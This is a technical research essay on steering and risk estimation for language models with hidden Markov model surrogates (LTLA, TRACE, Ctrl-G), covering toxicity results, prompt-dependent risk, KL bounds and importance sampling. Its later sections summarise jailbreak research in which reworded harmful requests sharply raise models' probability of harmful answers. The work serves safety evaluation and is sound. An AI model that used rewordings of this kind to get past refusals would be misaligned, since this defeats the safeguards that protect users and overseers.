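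A linear layer on the language model's activations predicts all the HMM's probabilities, separately for each position in the window. The limit of log₂ h bits from context to continuation no longer applies, because its proof requires the context to influence the continuation only through the state, and here the context also sets the emission probabilities. Such a model needs only one state to repeat a six-digit number, since the network can make the right digit nearly certain at each position. The states only have to represent how the coming tokens depend on each other.

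Grivas and colleagues tested the idea on EvaByte, a 6.5-billion-parameter model, and on a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 3B. The full model accepts more bytes when the draft's distribution is closer to its own, so the number accepted measures fit. EvaByte accepted an average of 5.19 of 8 bytes from independent predictions and 6.02 from a mixture of 128 components, which is a simpler model than an HMM. With 16-byte windows, HMMs with 32 states did better than such mixtures but were slow, and a tree-shaped model gave the best speed overall.

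They also found that retraining the last few layers of the language model raised acceptance considerably for 16-byte windows. Their explanation is that neither model had learned to produce activations suited to predicting 16 bytes ahead. This agrees with the LTLA comparison in which the larger encoders beat the linear layer.

The contexts here included requests, unlike those in the LTLA likelihood test. The draft models trained on about 900,000 examples formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, up to 8,192 bytes long, and learned to predict only the assistant's side. So a linear layer can adapt a tractable model to long contexts that include a user's request. But 16 bytes are only about four English tokens, and the method is flexible because its vocabulary is tiny. With a vocabulary 100 times as large, as in ordinary language models, training with more than four states or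 components would run out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

A compromise appears in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that fill in many tokens at the same time. Its method, CoDD, avoids predicting all the parameters of a tractable model because that scales badly to large vocabularies. Instead it multiplies a shared tractable model by independent neural predictions for the individual tokens. For an HMM, this would mean

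q(x₁, …, x_n | context) ∝ q_HMM(x₁, …, x_n) · f₁(x₁ | context) · … · f_n(x_n | context)

The neural factors f favour tokens that suit the context, and the HMM supplies the dependence between tokens. The sum can still be computed exactly, because the factors enter the backward recursion just as the token weights for toxicity do. The context can again affect the continuation without going through the hidden state, and no network has to predict millions of probabilities. But the factors and the backward values change with the context, so a steering system would have to recompute them at every token. A single estimate per prompt would need one extra backward pass.

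### Longer prompts and images

LTLA's likelihood test used contexts of at most 31 tokens, all generated by GPT-2 Large and none containing a question or an instruction. A request of several hundred tokens to a chat model differs from these contexts in length, kind and how much of the answer it determines. The encoder might help much more with such a request, because a prefix-only surrogate would have no information about it. Or the encoder might fail, because a belief over 4,096 states that is adequate for the middle of a short GPT-2 text may be far too coarse for a detailed request.

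The method doesn't limit the length of the prompt, because the linear layer receives one vector however much text came before. For a chat model, the training data would have to be answers to realistic prompts, with some of the cuts placed before the first token of the answer so that the encoder is also trained on cases where only the prompt is available. The prompts would also have to include harmful requests, so that the encoder could learn which activations precede a harmful answer.

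Yidou-Weng and colleagues came closest to such a set-up with images. A standard HMM takes only tokens as input, so it can't use a picture. Qwen2-VL-2B turns the picture into activations, which a linear layer can use like any others. They had the model caption the training images of Hateful Memes, a meme dataset for hate speech research, with the prompt "Describe this image." They cut each caption at a random point and, to save memory, kept only the last activation vector before the cut. A linear layer then mapped that vector's 1,536 numbers to a probability distribution over 152,100 hidden states.

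The resulting surrogate lowered the toxicity of new captions. The prompt in that test also told the model to avoid offensive language, an instruction absent from the training captions, so the encoder had to handle at least a small change of prompt. The test compared the captions with those from ordinary generation, prompting and sampling, but not with captions guided by an HMM that ignored the image, so it is unknown how much the surrogate gained from the image.

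## Does a surrogate that reads the context steer text better?

A surrogate that reads the context has steered text only slightly better in the tests published so far, most of them on GPT-2 Large. Compared with a system that used a standard HMM, LTLA, which sets the HMM's belief from the transformer's activations, produced somewhat less toxic text and wrote somewhat better sentences from keywords. However, the systems also differed in other ways that could explain these gains.

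### Guided decoding

All these systems use guided decoding, which changes the language model's next-token probabilities while it writes. For each candidate token x, the system multiplies the language model's probability by the surrogate's estimate that the finished text will be acceptable. It then divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

guided(x | context) = p(x | context) · q(acceptable | context, x) / Σ_x′ p(x′ | context) · q(acceptable | context, x′)

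Suppose the language model gives two candidates a probability of 0.5 each, and the surrogate estimates a 0.9 chance of an acceptable text after the first and 0.6 after the second. The products are 0.45 and 0.30, which rescale to guided probabilities of 60% and 40%. With a perfect surrogate, the result would be the same as sampling from the language model without guidance and discarding every unacceptable text.

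A system could also remove only the tokens that make an acceptable text impossible and leave the other probabilities alone. Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G with guidance, an open-source tool that does this. When the sentence had to end with "in the park", guidance added the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". So the surrogate's probabilities are useful even when a text either meets the condition or doesn't.

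### How TRACE scores toxicity

TRACE, a guided-decoding method by Weng and colleagues, uses a product of token weights as the probability that a text is non-toxic, because an HMM can average such a product exactly.

To fit the weights, they had GPT-2 Large continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, and chose weights that minimise

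(log of the non-toxicity score − sum of the log-weights)²

The logarithms make the loss larger for mistakes on toxic texts. If the product is 0.5, the loss is about 2.6 for a text with a non-toxicity score of 0.1 but only 0.35 for a text with a score of 0.9. Fitting the weights for a new attribute takes ten seconds at most, and the HMM stays the same.

A product of weights is still a crude classifier. Its cross-entropy for toxicity, a measure of the error in its predicted probabilities, was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. Weng and colleagues improve it by pushing the scores towards 0 or 1 before fitting. They convert each score to log-odds, multiply by 10, add 3 and convert back. A non-toxicity score of 0.2 becomes 0.00002, and 0.9 becomes almost exactly 1. During generation they reshape the HMM's estimate for each candidate token in a similar way. A larger multiplier at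 this stage makes the text less toxic but also less fluent.

TRACE's HMM for GPT-2 Large has 4,096 hidden states and was trained on 10 million 32-token texts. According to the *TRACE* code repository, GPT-2 generated each text from a start marker, with no prompt. The model card, *TRACE HMM Model (GPT2-Large)*, lists RealToxicityPrompts as the training data instead, but the paper's description matches the repository's, so the HMM is an unconditional surrogate.

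Weng and colleagues do not specify what the HMM does with the prompt during generation. Their formulas update the HMM's belief on all the text so far, without separating the prompt from the answer, but their pseudocode starts from an empty text. If the HMM reads the prompt as ordinary text, its belief contains what the forward algorithm can extract from the prompt. If it starts at the first generated token, TRACE is a prefix-only surrogate.

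### Results on toxicity

The standard test uses 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations generated for each. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 Perspective scores, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Perplexity is computed with GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the text. The last column measures variety.

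| GPT-2 Large with | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE, original scores | 0.353 | 0.196 | 25.44 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, reshaped for fitting only | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, reshaped at both stages | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
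| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

DExperts steers with two additional language models, one of which serves as a bad example. DPO retrains GPT-2 itself on pairs of better and worse texts. DPO's low perplexity is probably a bad sign, since its text also became much less varied.

LTLA's average maximum toxicity is 7% lower than TRACE's, at the same fluency and variety. The difference in toxicity probability amounts to ten prompts in 10,000, which could easily be chance. (The introduction to the LTLA paper presents the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 as a fall in average toxicity, but in the paper's full table these are toxicity probabilities.)

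It is unclear how much of the 7% comes from reading the context. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained this version of LTLA on GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts prompts, which resemble the test much more closely than TRACE's unprompted texts do. Better training text could explain the whole gain. A standard HMM trained on the same continuations would settle the question, but their table does not appear to include one, because its TRACE scores are identical to those Weng and colleagues had already published.

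Reshaping the scores made a far bigger difference than the encoder did. With the original scores, TRACE barely reduced toxicity, partly because those scores differ too little between toxic and non-toxic text. Suppose one continuation in ten has a non-toxicity score of 0.2 and the rest have 0.9. A perfect surrogate using these scores would reduce the share of toxic continuations from 10% to 2.4%. With the reshaped scores, it would reduce the share to about two in a million. TRACE therefore steers best with deliberately extreme scores, which no longer estimate the toxicity score Perspective would give the text.

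HMM quality also matters. As the HMM for GPT-2 Large improved during training, the average maximum toxicity of the guided text fell from roughly 0.21 to 0.17. The HMM's log-likelihood never rose above about −200. If that is the total for a 32-token text, the HMM still had a perplexity of 500 or more when it was steering well.

Results on Google's Gemma 2B were similar. TRACE lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.189, compared with 0.222 for DPO. In an earlier version of the paper, Weng and colleagues tried an HMM trained on a tenth of the data, and toxicity rose only to 0.195.

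TRACE can also combine attributes by multiplying their token weights. Guiding GPT-2 Large towards text that was both political and non-toxic raised the average political score from 0.169 to 0.344 and lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.386 to 0.190. Guiding for one attribute alone changed that attribute by nearly the same amount and left the other almost unchanged.

A test with 76 fictional and historical characters is harder to interpret because the same classifier steered the text and judged it. By that classifier's judgment, TRACE imitated most of the characters better than a prompt did. When Gemma 2B was asked to define freedom as Thor, TRACE's guidance led it to write about Loki and Odin. Those names fit the character, but the answer is about Norse gods and isn't written in the voice of one.

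### Image captions and longer texts

In the captioning test on Hateful Memes, Qwen2-VL-2B wrote 25 captions per image. Maximum toxicity was 0.249 for ordinary captions, 0.224 with a prompt designed to reduce toxicity and 0.188 with LTLA.

The guided captions also had a prompt against offensive language, so the surrogate's own contribution is probably closer to the drop from 0.224 to 0.188. The surrogate also made the captions less predictable, raising perplexity from 2.46 to 3.56. The test didn't include an HMM that ignored the image, which might have steered the captions away from offensive words just as well.

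In another test, GPT-2 Large wrote 1,000-token continuations while the surrogate looked 128 tokens ahead. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity and variety hardly changed. LTLA can therefore steer texts much longer than the 32 tokens it was trained on. But this comparison also lacks a standard HMM, which may reduce toxicity nearly as well over long stretches because the same words are offensive throughout the text.

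### Results on keywords

On CommonGen, both LTLA and the standard HMM used all the required words every time, so the comparison is about sentence quality. LTLA's BLEU-4 score, which counts overlaps of up to four words, was 0.321 on the test set, against 0.290 for the standard HMM.

The 0.290 is Zhang and colleagues' published score for GeLaTo, which used 4,096 hidden states. Ctrl-G had since reached 0.315 with a plain HMM of 32,768 states and the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. LTLA leads GeLaTo by 0.031 but Ctrl-G by only 0.006. On the validation set, Ctrl-G scored slightly higher than LTLA, 0.321 to 0.320.

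Yidou-Weng and colleagues also compared different encoders in their own runs, with two limits on the length of the sentence:

| Surrogate | BLEU-4, at most 20 tokens | BLEU-4, at most 32 tokens | Highest perplexity, at most 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HMM | 0.301 | 0.303 | 1,570 |
| HMM with linear encoder | 0.303 | 0.311 | 672 |
| HMM with extra attention block | 0.297 | 0.320 | 1,065 |

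The attention block's score of 0.320 matches LTLA's validation score in the main comparison, so the main result seems to come from this larger encoder. The linear layer, LTLA's default, gained at most 0.008 over the standard HMM. With the shorter limit, the attention block did slightly worse than no encoder. The clearest benefit of an encoder in these runs was that the worst sentences became less unnatural.

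The result is better than it looks for a system that has to run quickly. Adding an encoder to LTLA's usual 4,096-state HMM improved the sentences about as much as using eight times as many states, which would require 64 times as much computation per transition.

These runs do not test how well a surrogate reads a prompt, however, because GPT-2 starts without one. The encoder's only input is the few words of the sentence that GPT-2 has already written.

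### Errors that cancel

The encoder improved predictions much more than it improved steering. It lowered perplexity by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token alone, but guided decoding takes that token's probability from the language model.

Many of the surrogate's other errors also have no effect on steering. Suppose its estimate is wrong by the same factor κ for every candidate token:

q(acceptable | context, x) = κ · p(acceptable | context, x)

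In the formula for guided decoding, κ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. In the first example, the true chances of an acceptable text might be 0.9 and 0.6, while the surrogate estimates 0.45 and 0.30. The guided probabilities are still the correct 60% and 40%. But the surrogate estimates a 62.5% chance of an unacceptable text before guidance, when the true chance is 25%.

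The factor may differ from one context to the next, as long as it is the same for all candidates at a given point. Ignoring a prompt can easily cause this kind of error. If the prompt makes an event ten times as likely whichever token comes next, a surrogate that ignores the prompt will underestimate the event tenfold for every candidate, and this will not affect the steering.

An encoder mostly corrects what the candidates have in common. LTLA computes one belief for the whole context and leaves it to the HMM to compare the candidates. In the earlier example with a polite state A and an abusive state B, a user asks for an insult. A prefix-only surrogate starts with a probability of 0.1 for B, and an encoder that recognises the request raises this to 0.95. Suppose the language model is equally likely to begin with a neutral word or a courteous one:

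| | Prefix-only surrogate | Surrogate with encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the forbidden word after the neutral token | 0.100 | 0.276 |
| Chance of the forbidden word after the courteous token | 0.065 | 0.196 |
| Guided probability of the courteous token | 51.0% | 52.6% |

The encoder roughly triples both estimates of harm, but it changes the guided probability by less than two percentage points. The cancellation isn't exact here, because a different belief also changes how much the candidates differ.

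Reshaping the estimates during generation, as TRACE does, weakens the cancellation further. Suppose a system doubles the log-odds of every estimate. The correct values of 0.9 and 0.6 then give the first token a guided probability of 59%, while the halved values of 0.45 and 0.30 give it 72%. In this case, underestimating the chance of an acceptable text makes the guidance too strong. A detoxification test could show this error as an improvement, because stronger guidance makes the text less toxic.

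Nothing cancels when one candidate settles the event immediately and the others leave it open. This happened when Ctrl-G made Llama 3.1 8B give final answers to maths problems too early.

Good steering is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate's estimates of harm are accurate. Accurate estimates are also weak evidence that it will steer well. A surrogate could correctly put the chance of an unacceptable text at 25% at that point, but if it gave the same figure after each of the two candidates, it couldn't help choose between them.

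Steering reveals even less when harms are rare. To steer away from harm, a system multiplies each candidate token's probability by the probability that no harm follows, which is close to 1 for every candidate. Suppose two equally likely tokens lead to harm with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. Perfect guidance would give the riskier token a probability of 49.98%, while a surrogate that underestimated both risks by a factor of a hundred would give it 50.00%. Tests of the generated text are unlikely to detect this difference.

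## How does ignoring the prompt skew estimates of harmful continuations?

Suppose a surrogate learns from a language model's answers to a large set of prompts, without the prompts, and that it learns perfectly. Before an answer begins, its estimate for a harm event is

q(harm) = Σ P(prompt) · p(harm | prompt), over all prompts in the set

where P(prompt) is the share of the set that each prompt makes up. This is an average, and it is the same for every prompt. More training text or more hidden states cannot improve it, because the surrogate is already exactly right about the answers as a whole.

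If 99% of the prompts lead to harm with probability 0.0001 and the other 1% with probability 0.3, a surrogate that ignores the prompt gives every prompt the same estimate of 0.99 · 0.0001 + 0.01 · 0.3, or about 0.0031. That is about 31 times too high for the ordinary prompts and 97 times too low for the risky ones.

The risky prompts make up 1% of the set but contribute 97% of the total risk. Whenever a few prompts account for most of the harm, the average is too high for most prompts and too low for the risky ones. Because a surrogate that ignores the prompt assigns this average to every prompt, a filter that blocked prompts with an estimated risk above 1% would let them all through, and one with a limit of 0.1% would block them all.

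The average still gives a good estimate of the total number of harmful answers. A million prompts drawn from the same mix would lead to about 3,100, as the surrogate predicts. But the surrogate would predict the same number if every prompt had a risk of 0.0031. In the actual mix, 100 random prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one with a risk of 0.3.

Separate risk estimates for each prompt make it possible to forecast how likely other prompts are to include one above a given level of risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test with 7,725 harmful queries, in which the estimates for 30% of them were enough to make this forecast fairly accurately for the rest. An average over the same queries would not have been enough.

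### When the prompts change

Even the count goes wrong if the prompts under assessment differ from the ones behind the training text. With the same two kinds of prompt, the surrogate's estimate depends heavily on how many risky ones were in the training set:

| Risky prompts in training | Estimate for every prompt | For an ordinary prompt | For a risky prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00013 | 1.3 times too high | 2,300 times too low |
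| 1% | 0.0031 | 31 times too high | 97 times too low |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1,500 times too high | 2 times too low |

Safety testers often use test sets with a large share of risky prompts. If half the prompts are risky, the true average risk is 0.15, and a surrogate from the middle row underestimates it by a factor of 48. A surrogate trained on the testers' own set would get the average right but raise a false alarm about nearly every ordinary user.

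A surrogate distilled from a chat model's unprompted small talk probably behaves most like the top row, although it does not average over any set of user prompts.

One remedy is to sort the prompts into the two kinds and fit one HMM to the answers of each, which in this example would make both estimates exact. Real prompts don't fall into two uniform kinds, so each HMM would still average over the differences within its group. A prompt-initialised surrogate takes the sorting much further, because its encoder can give every prompt its own mixture of thousands of states. But the encoder learns from a particular set of prompts. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained a separate surrogate for each of their three tests with GPT-2 models, on text from a source chosen to suit the test, so their results don't show how well an encoder works on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

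### What the answer reveals

Once the model starts to write, a prefix-only surrogate can begin to infer the prompt. In the example, the odds that a prompt is risky are 1 to 99 before the answer begins. If the first token is twice as likely after a risky prompt as after an ordinary one, Bayes' rule doubles the odds to 2 to 99. If every further token also doubles them, they are 64 to 99 after six tokens and 128 to 99 after seven, so the surrogate assigns a risky prompt a probability above one half only after the seventh token.

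Suppose for simplicity that these tokens only reveal the kind of prompt and leave the true risk at 0.3. The surrogate's estimate after a risky prompt then improves as follows:

| Tokens written | Probability that the prompt is risky | Estimated risk | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0031 | 97 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.023 | 13 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.27 | 1.1 |

After an ordinary prompt, when each token of the answer halves the odds, the estimate falls to 0.00012 within seven tokens, close to the true 0.0001. For both kinds of prompt, the estimate is least accurate before the answer begins.

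The number of tokens needed is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the odds against a risky prompt, divided by the average evidence per token in bits. That average is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions after the two kinds of prompt. If one prompt in a million is risky, about 20 tokens are needed when each supplies one bit, which doubles the odds. When each supplies a tenth of a bit, about 200 are needed, and many harmful answers are complete by then.

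A token that usually starts a harmless answer can also start a harmful one, as the courteous "Certainly" does after a request for an insult. Suppose 1% of prompts are risky, and the model begins 30% of its answers to them with "Sure", compared with 50% of its answers to ordinary prompts. The answers to risky prompts that begin with "Sure" are all harmful, and no other answers are. After a risky prompt, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.3, but the surrogate ignores the prompt and estimates 0.003, which is too low by a factor of 100. Once the model has written "Sure", the true probability is 1. The surrogate's estimate rises only to 0.006, because 49.5% of all answers are harmless ones that begin with "Sure" and only 0.3% are harmful ones. It is now too low by a factor of about 165.

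A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is strong evidence that the prompt was risky, but it also makes a harmful continuation unlikely. A surrogate that had learned only to recognise risky prompts would raise its estimate of harm after a refusal, when it should lower it. An HMM can avoid this mistake if it has separate states for refusing and complying. Refusals are worded similarly enough that training should produce these states.

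At each of these points, the estimate should be the probability of harm given both the prompt and the generated prefix. *ProbGuard* (2026), a method for stopping unsafe answers early, defines risk this way. To estimate it, the language model completes the same unfinished answer many times, and a judge decides what share of the complete answers are unsafe. A prefix-only surrogate can at best match the average of this probability over all the prompts that could have led to the same prefix.

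### The same error inside an HMM

In a real HMM, the belief about the hidden state includes what can be inferred from the prompt. In the earlier two-state HMM, the backward values for a forbidden word within two tokens are 0.054 in the polite state A and 0.312 in the abusive state B. A prefix-only surrogate with a belief of 5% in B estimates the risk at 6.7%. If an encoder recognises a request for abuse and raises that belief to 90%, the estimate becomes 28.6%. If the second belief is right, ignoring the prompt makes the estimate about four times too low. In this HMM the factor could never exceed 0.312 / 0.054, or about six, but in the example with ordinary and risky prompts it could reach 3,000. The error from a wrong belief thus depends on how much the backward values differ, and it is greatest for events that are almost impossible from most states and likely from a few. The factor also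 shrinks over longer continuations. Over ten tokens, the two beliefs give estimates of 42% and 68%.

The HMM also updates on the answer differently than the odds calculation suggests. A prompt stays the same throughout an answer, but this HMM switches between A and B with probability 0.1 at each token. If every token is twice as likely in B as in A, the probability of B rises from 5% to 64% in three tokens, because the HMM allows for a switch to abusive text at each token. But it never rises above about 90%, however long the abuse continues, because the HMM also allows for a switch back to polite text. A lower switching probability would raise this limit.

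### Harm that depends on the question

All these errors concern how likely a set of continuations is. The set itself can also be wrong, because whether a continuation is harmful can depend on the prompt. "Yes, that is safe" is a harmless answer to a question about drinking tap water where the water is clean, but a dangerous answer to a question about mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a toxic gas. No list of phrases can separate the two cases, because the continuations are identical.

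To write this down, let h(prompt, continuation) be 1 if the continuation is harmful as an answer to the prompt and 0 otherwise. The true risk is

p(harm | prompt) = Σ p(continuation | prompt) · h(prompt, continuation)

A surrogate with one fixed harm event replaces h(prompt, continuation) with a function of the continuation alone. If harm depends on the prompt, that event is misspecified, and computing its probability exactly doesn't fix the error.

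Suppose a model answers "Yes, that is safe" with probability 0.95 when asked about tap water and 0.001 when asked about bleach. The answer is harmful only for bleach, so the true risks are zero and 0.1%. If the harm event is the phrase itself, a perfect surrogate that reads the prompt estimates the risks as 95% and 0.1%. A surrogate that ignores the prompt might estimate 5% for both. For tap water, this is a worse estimate of the phrase's probability but is closer to the true risk. A better belief can therefore make an estimate of harm worse when the event is poorly defined, and anyone testing an encoder on such harms could easily blame the belief for a fault in the event.

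The token weights that Weng and colleagues use for toxicity have the same limitation, and extending them to the prompt would not remove it, because the prompt's tokens would only contribute a constant factor. A prompt that quotes several slurs might have a product of 0.2, and the estimated probability of toxicity would then be at least 80%, even if the model replied with a polite refusal. A product of separate weights also can't capture harm that arises only when two harmless pieces of text are combined. The question about bleach and the answer "Yes, that is safe" contain no offensive words, so their product stays near 1.

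The definition of the event affects only the HMM's backward values, so an evaluator could define a new event for each prompt and recompute those values without retraining any model. The hard part is deciding which continuations are harmful for each prompt. An easier compromise is to use a single automaton with two start states, one for questions about something dangerous and one for all other prompts. "Yes, that is safe" would count as harmful only from the first state. A classifier would select the start state based on the prompt. The same table of backward values would then work for all prompts, but every classification error would affect the estimate.

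Evaluators who sample complete answers can avoid the problem by showing the judge the question as well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures several traits, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user has just asserted. By contrast, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define harm by a test applied only to the answer. This need not cause errors in their setting, because they analyse one fixed prompt at a time and could use a different test for each.

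### How much the wording of a request matters

The risks of 0.0001 and 0.3 above are invented, but measured risks can differ even more, including between prompts that ask for the same thing. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues measured such risks in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) with a method they call bounded continuation analysis. It examines the most likely beginnings of a model's answer and adds up the probabilities of those that a judge considers harmful.

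The analysis builds a tree of possible answers. At each point it keeps the most probable next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. After eight tokens there are at most 2^8, or 256, beginnings of answers. A language model, Qwen2.5 7B, labels each one harmful or safe, given the prompt. The harmful mass is the total probability of the beginnings labeled harmful.

Kapoor and colleagues discard tokens without rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If they keep the two most likely tokens, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06, the other 0.04 counts as unknown. If every step lost 0.04, the tree would cover 0.96^8, or 72%, of the model's answers, and it covers much less where the model is undecided between many tokens. Since the unknown part can only add harm, the harmful mass is a lower bound on the probability that the judge would find an eight-token beginning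 harmful. It is also a lower bound for complete answers if an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, as Nazeri and colleagues' definition of harm requires.

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful behaviours in areas such as fraud, malware and harassment. When the four models always wrote their most probable token, none of them gave a harmful answer to any of the direct requests. Kapoor and colleagues then put each request into 18 other forms known to weaken refusals, and recorded the highest harmful mass among them:

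| Model | Direct request | Highest of 18 rewordings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | about 230 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | about 230 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | about 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | about 70 times |

An unconditional or prefix-only surrogate gives the direct request and the rewording the same estimate before the answer begins. Qwen2.5 7B puts a mass of 0.004 on harmful continuations after the direct request and 0.907 after the rewording. The best single compromise is about 0.06, which is 15 times too high for the direct request and 15 times too low for the rewording. The effect of rewording also varies between models, so a correction worked out on one would not carry over to another. Mistral has by far the highest mass on direct requests, but both Qwen models overtake it once the requests are reworded.

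Eight tokens are about six English words, enough to see whether a model is starting to comply but rarely enough to contain the harmful content itself. Kapoor and colleagues therefore compared the harmful mass with complete answers. They took 30 of the behaviours in all 18 forms, sampled 100 answers to each of these 540 prompts, and had a different classifier judge them. The rank correlation between the harmful mass and the share of harmful answers was 0.72 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.73 for the larger one, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, where 1 would mean that both put the prompts in the same order. Choosing the form with the highest harmful mass for each behaviour gave 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing a form at random.

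The harmful mass thus helps show which prompts are riskier, but a rank correlation doesn't show that its values are right, because the order would be the same if they were all ten times too low. Even the order may be unreliable, according to a further experiment. In 38% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, an automatic search for risky prompts found at least one that led to a harmful answer. When the search returned the candidate with the highest harmful mass, that candidate led to a harmful answer in only 18% to 37% of runs.

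The table shows the worst of those 18 forms, which were designed to get past refusals, so it is little guide to ordinary users. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, xAI's Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, worded as different users might ask them, without trying to trick the model. The probability of a harmful answer still often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 with Qwen2.5 7B and from about one in eight million to 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B.

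These figures again come from the worst of 25 paraphrases, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. But direct sampling from the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers about as often as estimated. The very low starting values are less certain, since 10,000 samples are too few to confirm a probability of one in eight million.

Paraphrases are a hard test for a surrogate because they share a topic. An HMM that treated the prompt as ordinary text might infer that the conversation is about prejudice, but it would probably give similar estimates for two versions of the same question, even if the language model responds to them very differently. The language model's activations are a more promising way to predict that difference than the words themselves, since they determine whether the model refuses or complies.

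### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared an HMM's estimate of harm with the language model's true rate prompt by prompt, so the size of real HMMs' errors is unknown. The measurements above show how much the true risk varies, and the averaging argument shows what a perfect surrogate would do with that variation.

Existing evaluations measure other things, such as the toxicity of guided text or the probability of whole continuations, which rare harms barely affect. In one test by Dang and colleagues, an HMM guided Llama 3.1 8B in translating a user's request into a correctly formatted command for another program. With 16 candidate answers generated in parallel, 71.5% of commands were correct using an HMM with 1,024 states, and 71.6% using one with 16,384 states. Dang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a very accurate HMM. This is because it reweights the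 candidates by the language model's own probabilities, which corrects many of the HMM's errors. An estimate of harm taken directly from the HMM has no such correction.

The comparison would not be hard to make. It would need an event that both models can evaluate, such as the appearance of any word on a list, so that errors in the surrogate's estimates don't get mixed up with disagreements about what counts as harm. The language model would write many answers to each prompt, and the share containing a listed word would be the true rate. An unconditional surrogate, a prefix-only surrogate and a surrogate with an encoder would each estimate that rate for the same prompts. The result would be the ratio of the estimated rate to the true rate for each prompt, before the first token and after each of the first few tokens.

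For an event with a probability of 1%, about 10,000 answers per prompt are enough for a relative error of 10%, so a thousand prompts would take 10 million answers. Weng and colleagues sampled that many texts from GPT-2 Large to train their HMM, which took about 18 hours on a single graphics card.

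## Can a surrogate's estimate become a bound on the real model?

An HMM computes the probability of a harm event exactly, but only for text that the HMM itself would write. If it puts the event at one in a million after some prompt, the language model's probability could be almost anything, unless someone also knows how far apart the two models are after that prompt. Pinsker's inequality turns such knowledge into a limit on the error:

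|p(event | prompt) − q(event | prompt)| ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2)

The KL divergence here compares the two models' distributions over complete continuations of this one prompt, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). The inequality holds for all events at once.

If the gap is 0.1 nats per token, the surrogate's perplexity is only about 11% higher than the language model's. Over 32 tokens, however, the gap adds up to 3.2 nats, and the inequality limits the error to √1.6, or about 1.26. This limit is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require a gap of at most 0.0002 nats over the entire answer.

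Pinsker's inequality is crude for rare events, but a sharper calculation doesn't help much. Sorting the continuations into harmful and harmless ones cannot increase the KL divergence. If P is the language model's probability of harm and Q the surrogate's, then

P · ln(P / Q) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P) / (1 − Q)) ≤ KL(p ‖ q)

If the gap is 3.2 nats and the surrogate's estimate is one in a million, the real model's probability P can be as high as 27%. If the gap were a thousand times smaller, P could still be as high as 0.06%, which is 600 times the estimate.

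Real HMMs are probably much further from their language models than 0.1 nats per token. The HMM that Weng and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 Large seems to have had a perplexity of 500 or more, compared with about 26 for GPT-2 Large's own text in their toxicity test. That is a gap of about 3 nats per token, or nearly 100 nats for a 32-token answer. The two perplexities come from different texts, so this is only a rough guess.

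Researchers also usually measure the gap as an average over prompts, which can hide a large gap on one of them. If the gap is 0.01 nats for 99 prompts and 10 nats for the hundredth, the average is 0.11 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average error to 0.23, but it gives no useful limit for the hundredth prompt. An evaluator could measure the gap for that prompt alone by sampling answers from the language model and comparing their log-probabilities under both models. But if harmful answers are rare, the samples will contain few or none of them.

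### Correcting the surrogate with the real model

A surrogate can still be useful for finding harmful texts, because we can then compute their true probabilities with the language model. This is importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and reweights them to match the distribution of interest.

An HMM is convenient because its backward values can guide it to generate texts from the harm event directly. Every finished text belongs to the event, however rare the event is. The language model then reads each text after the real prompt to get its true probability, and the estimate is

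p(harm | prompt) ≈ q(harm | prompt) · (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ | prompt) / q(xᵢ | prompt)

where x₁ to xₙ are the sampled texts. The first factor is the surrogate's own exact answer, and the average corrects it.

In a small example, the harmful event contains only two texts. The language model gives them probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, so the true risk is 0.004. The surrogate gives them 0.0001 and 0.0003, so its estimate is 0.0004, ten times too low. The ratio of the model's probability to the surrogate's, p/q, is 30 for the first text and 3.33 for the second. Sampling from the surrogate conditioned on harm produces the first text a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time. The average ratio is therefore 0.25 · 30 + 0.75 · 3.33 = 10, and multiplying it by 0.0004 gives the correct 0.004.

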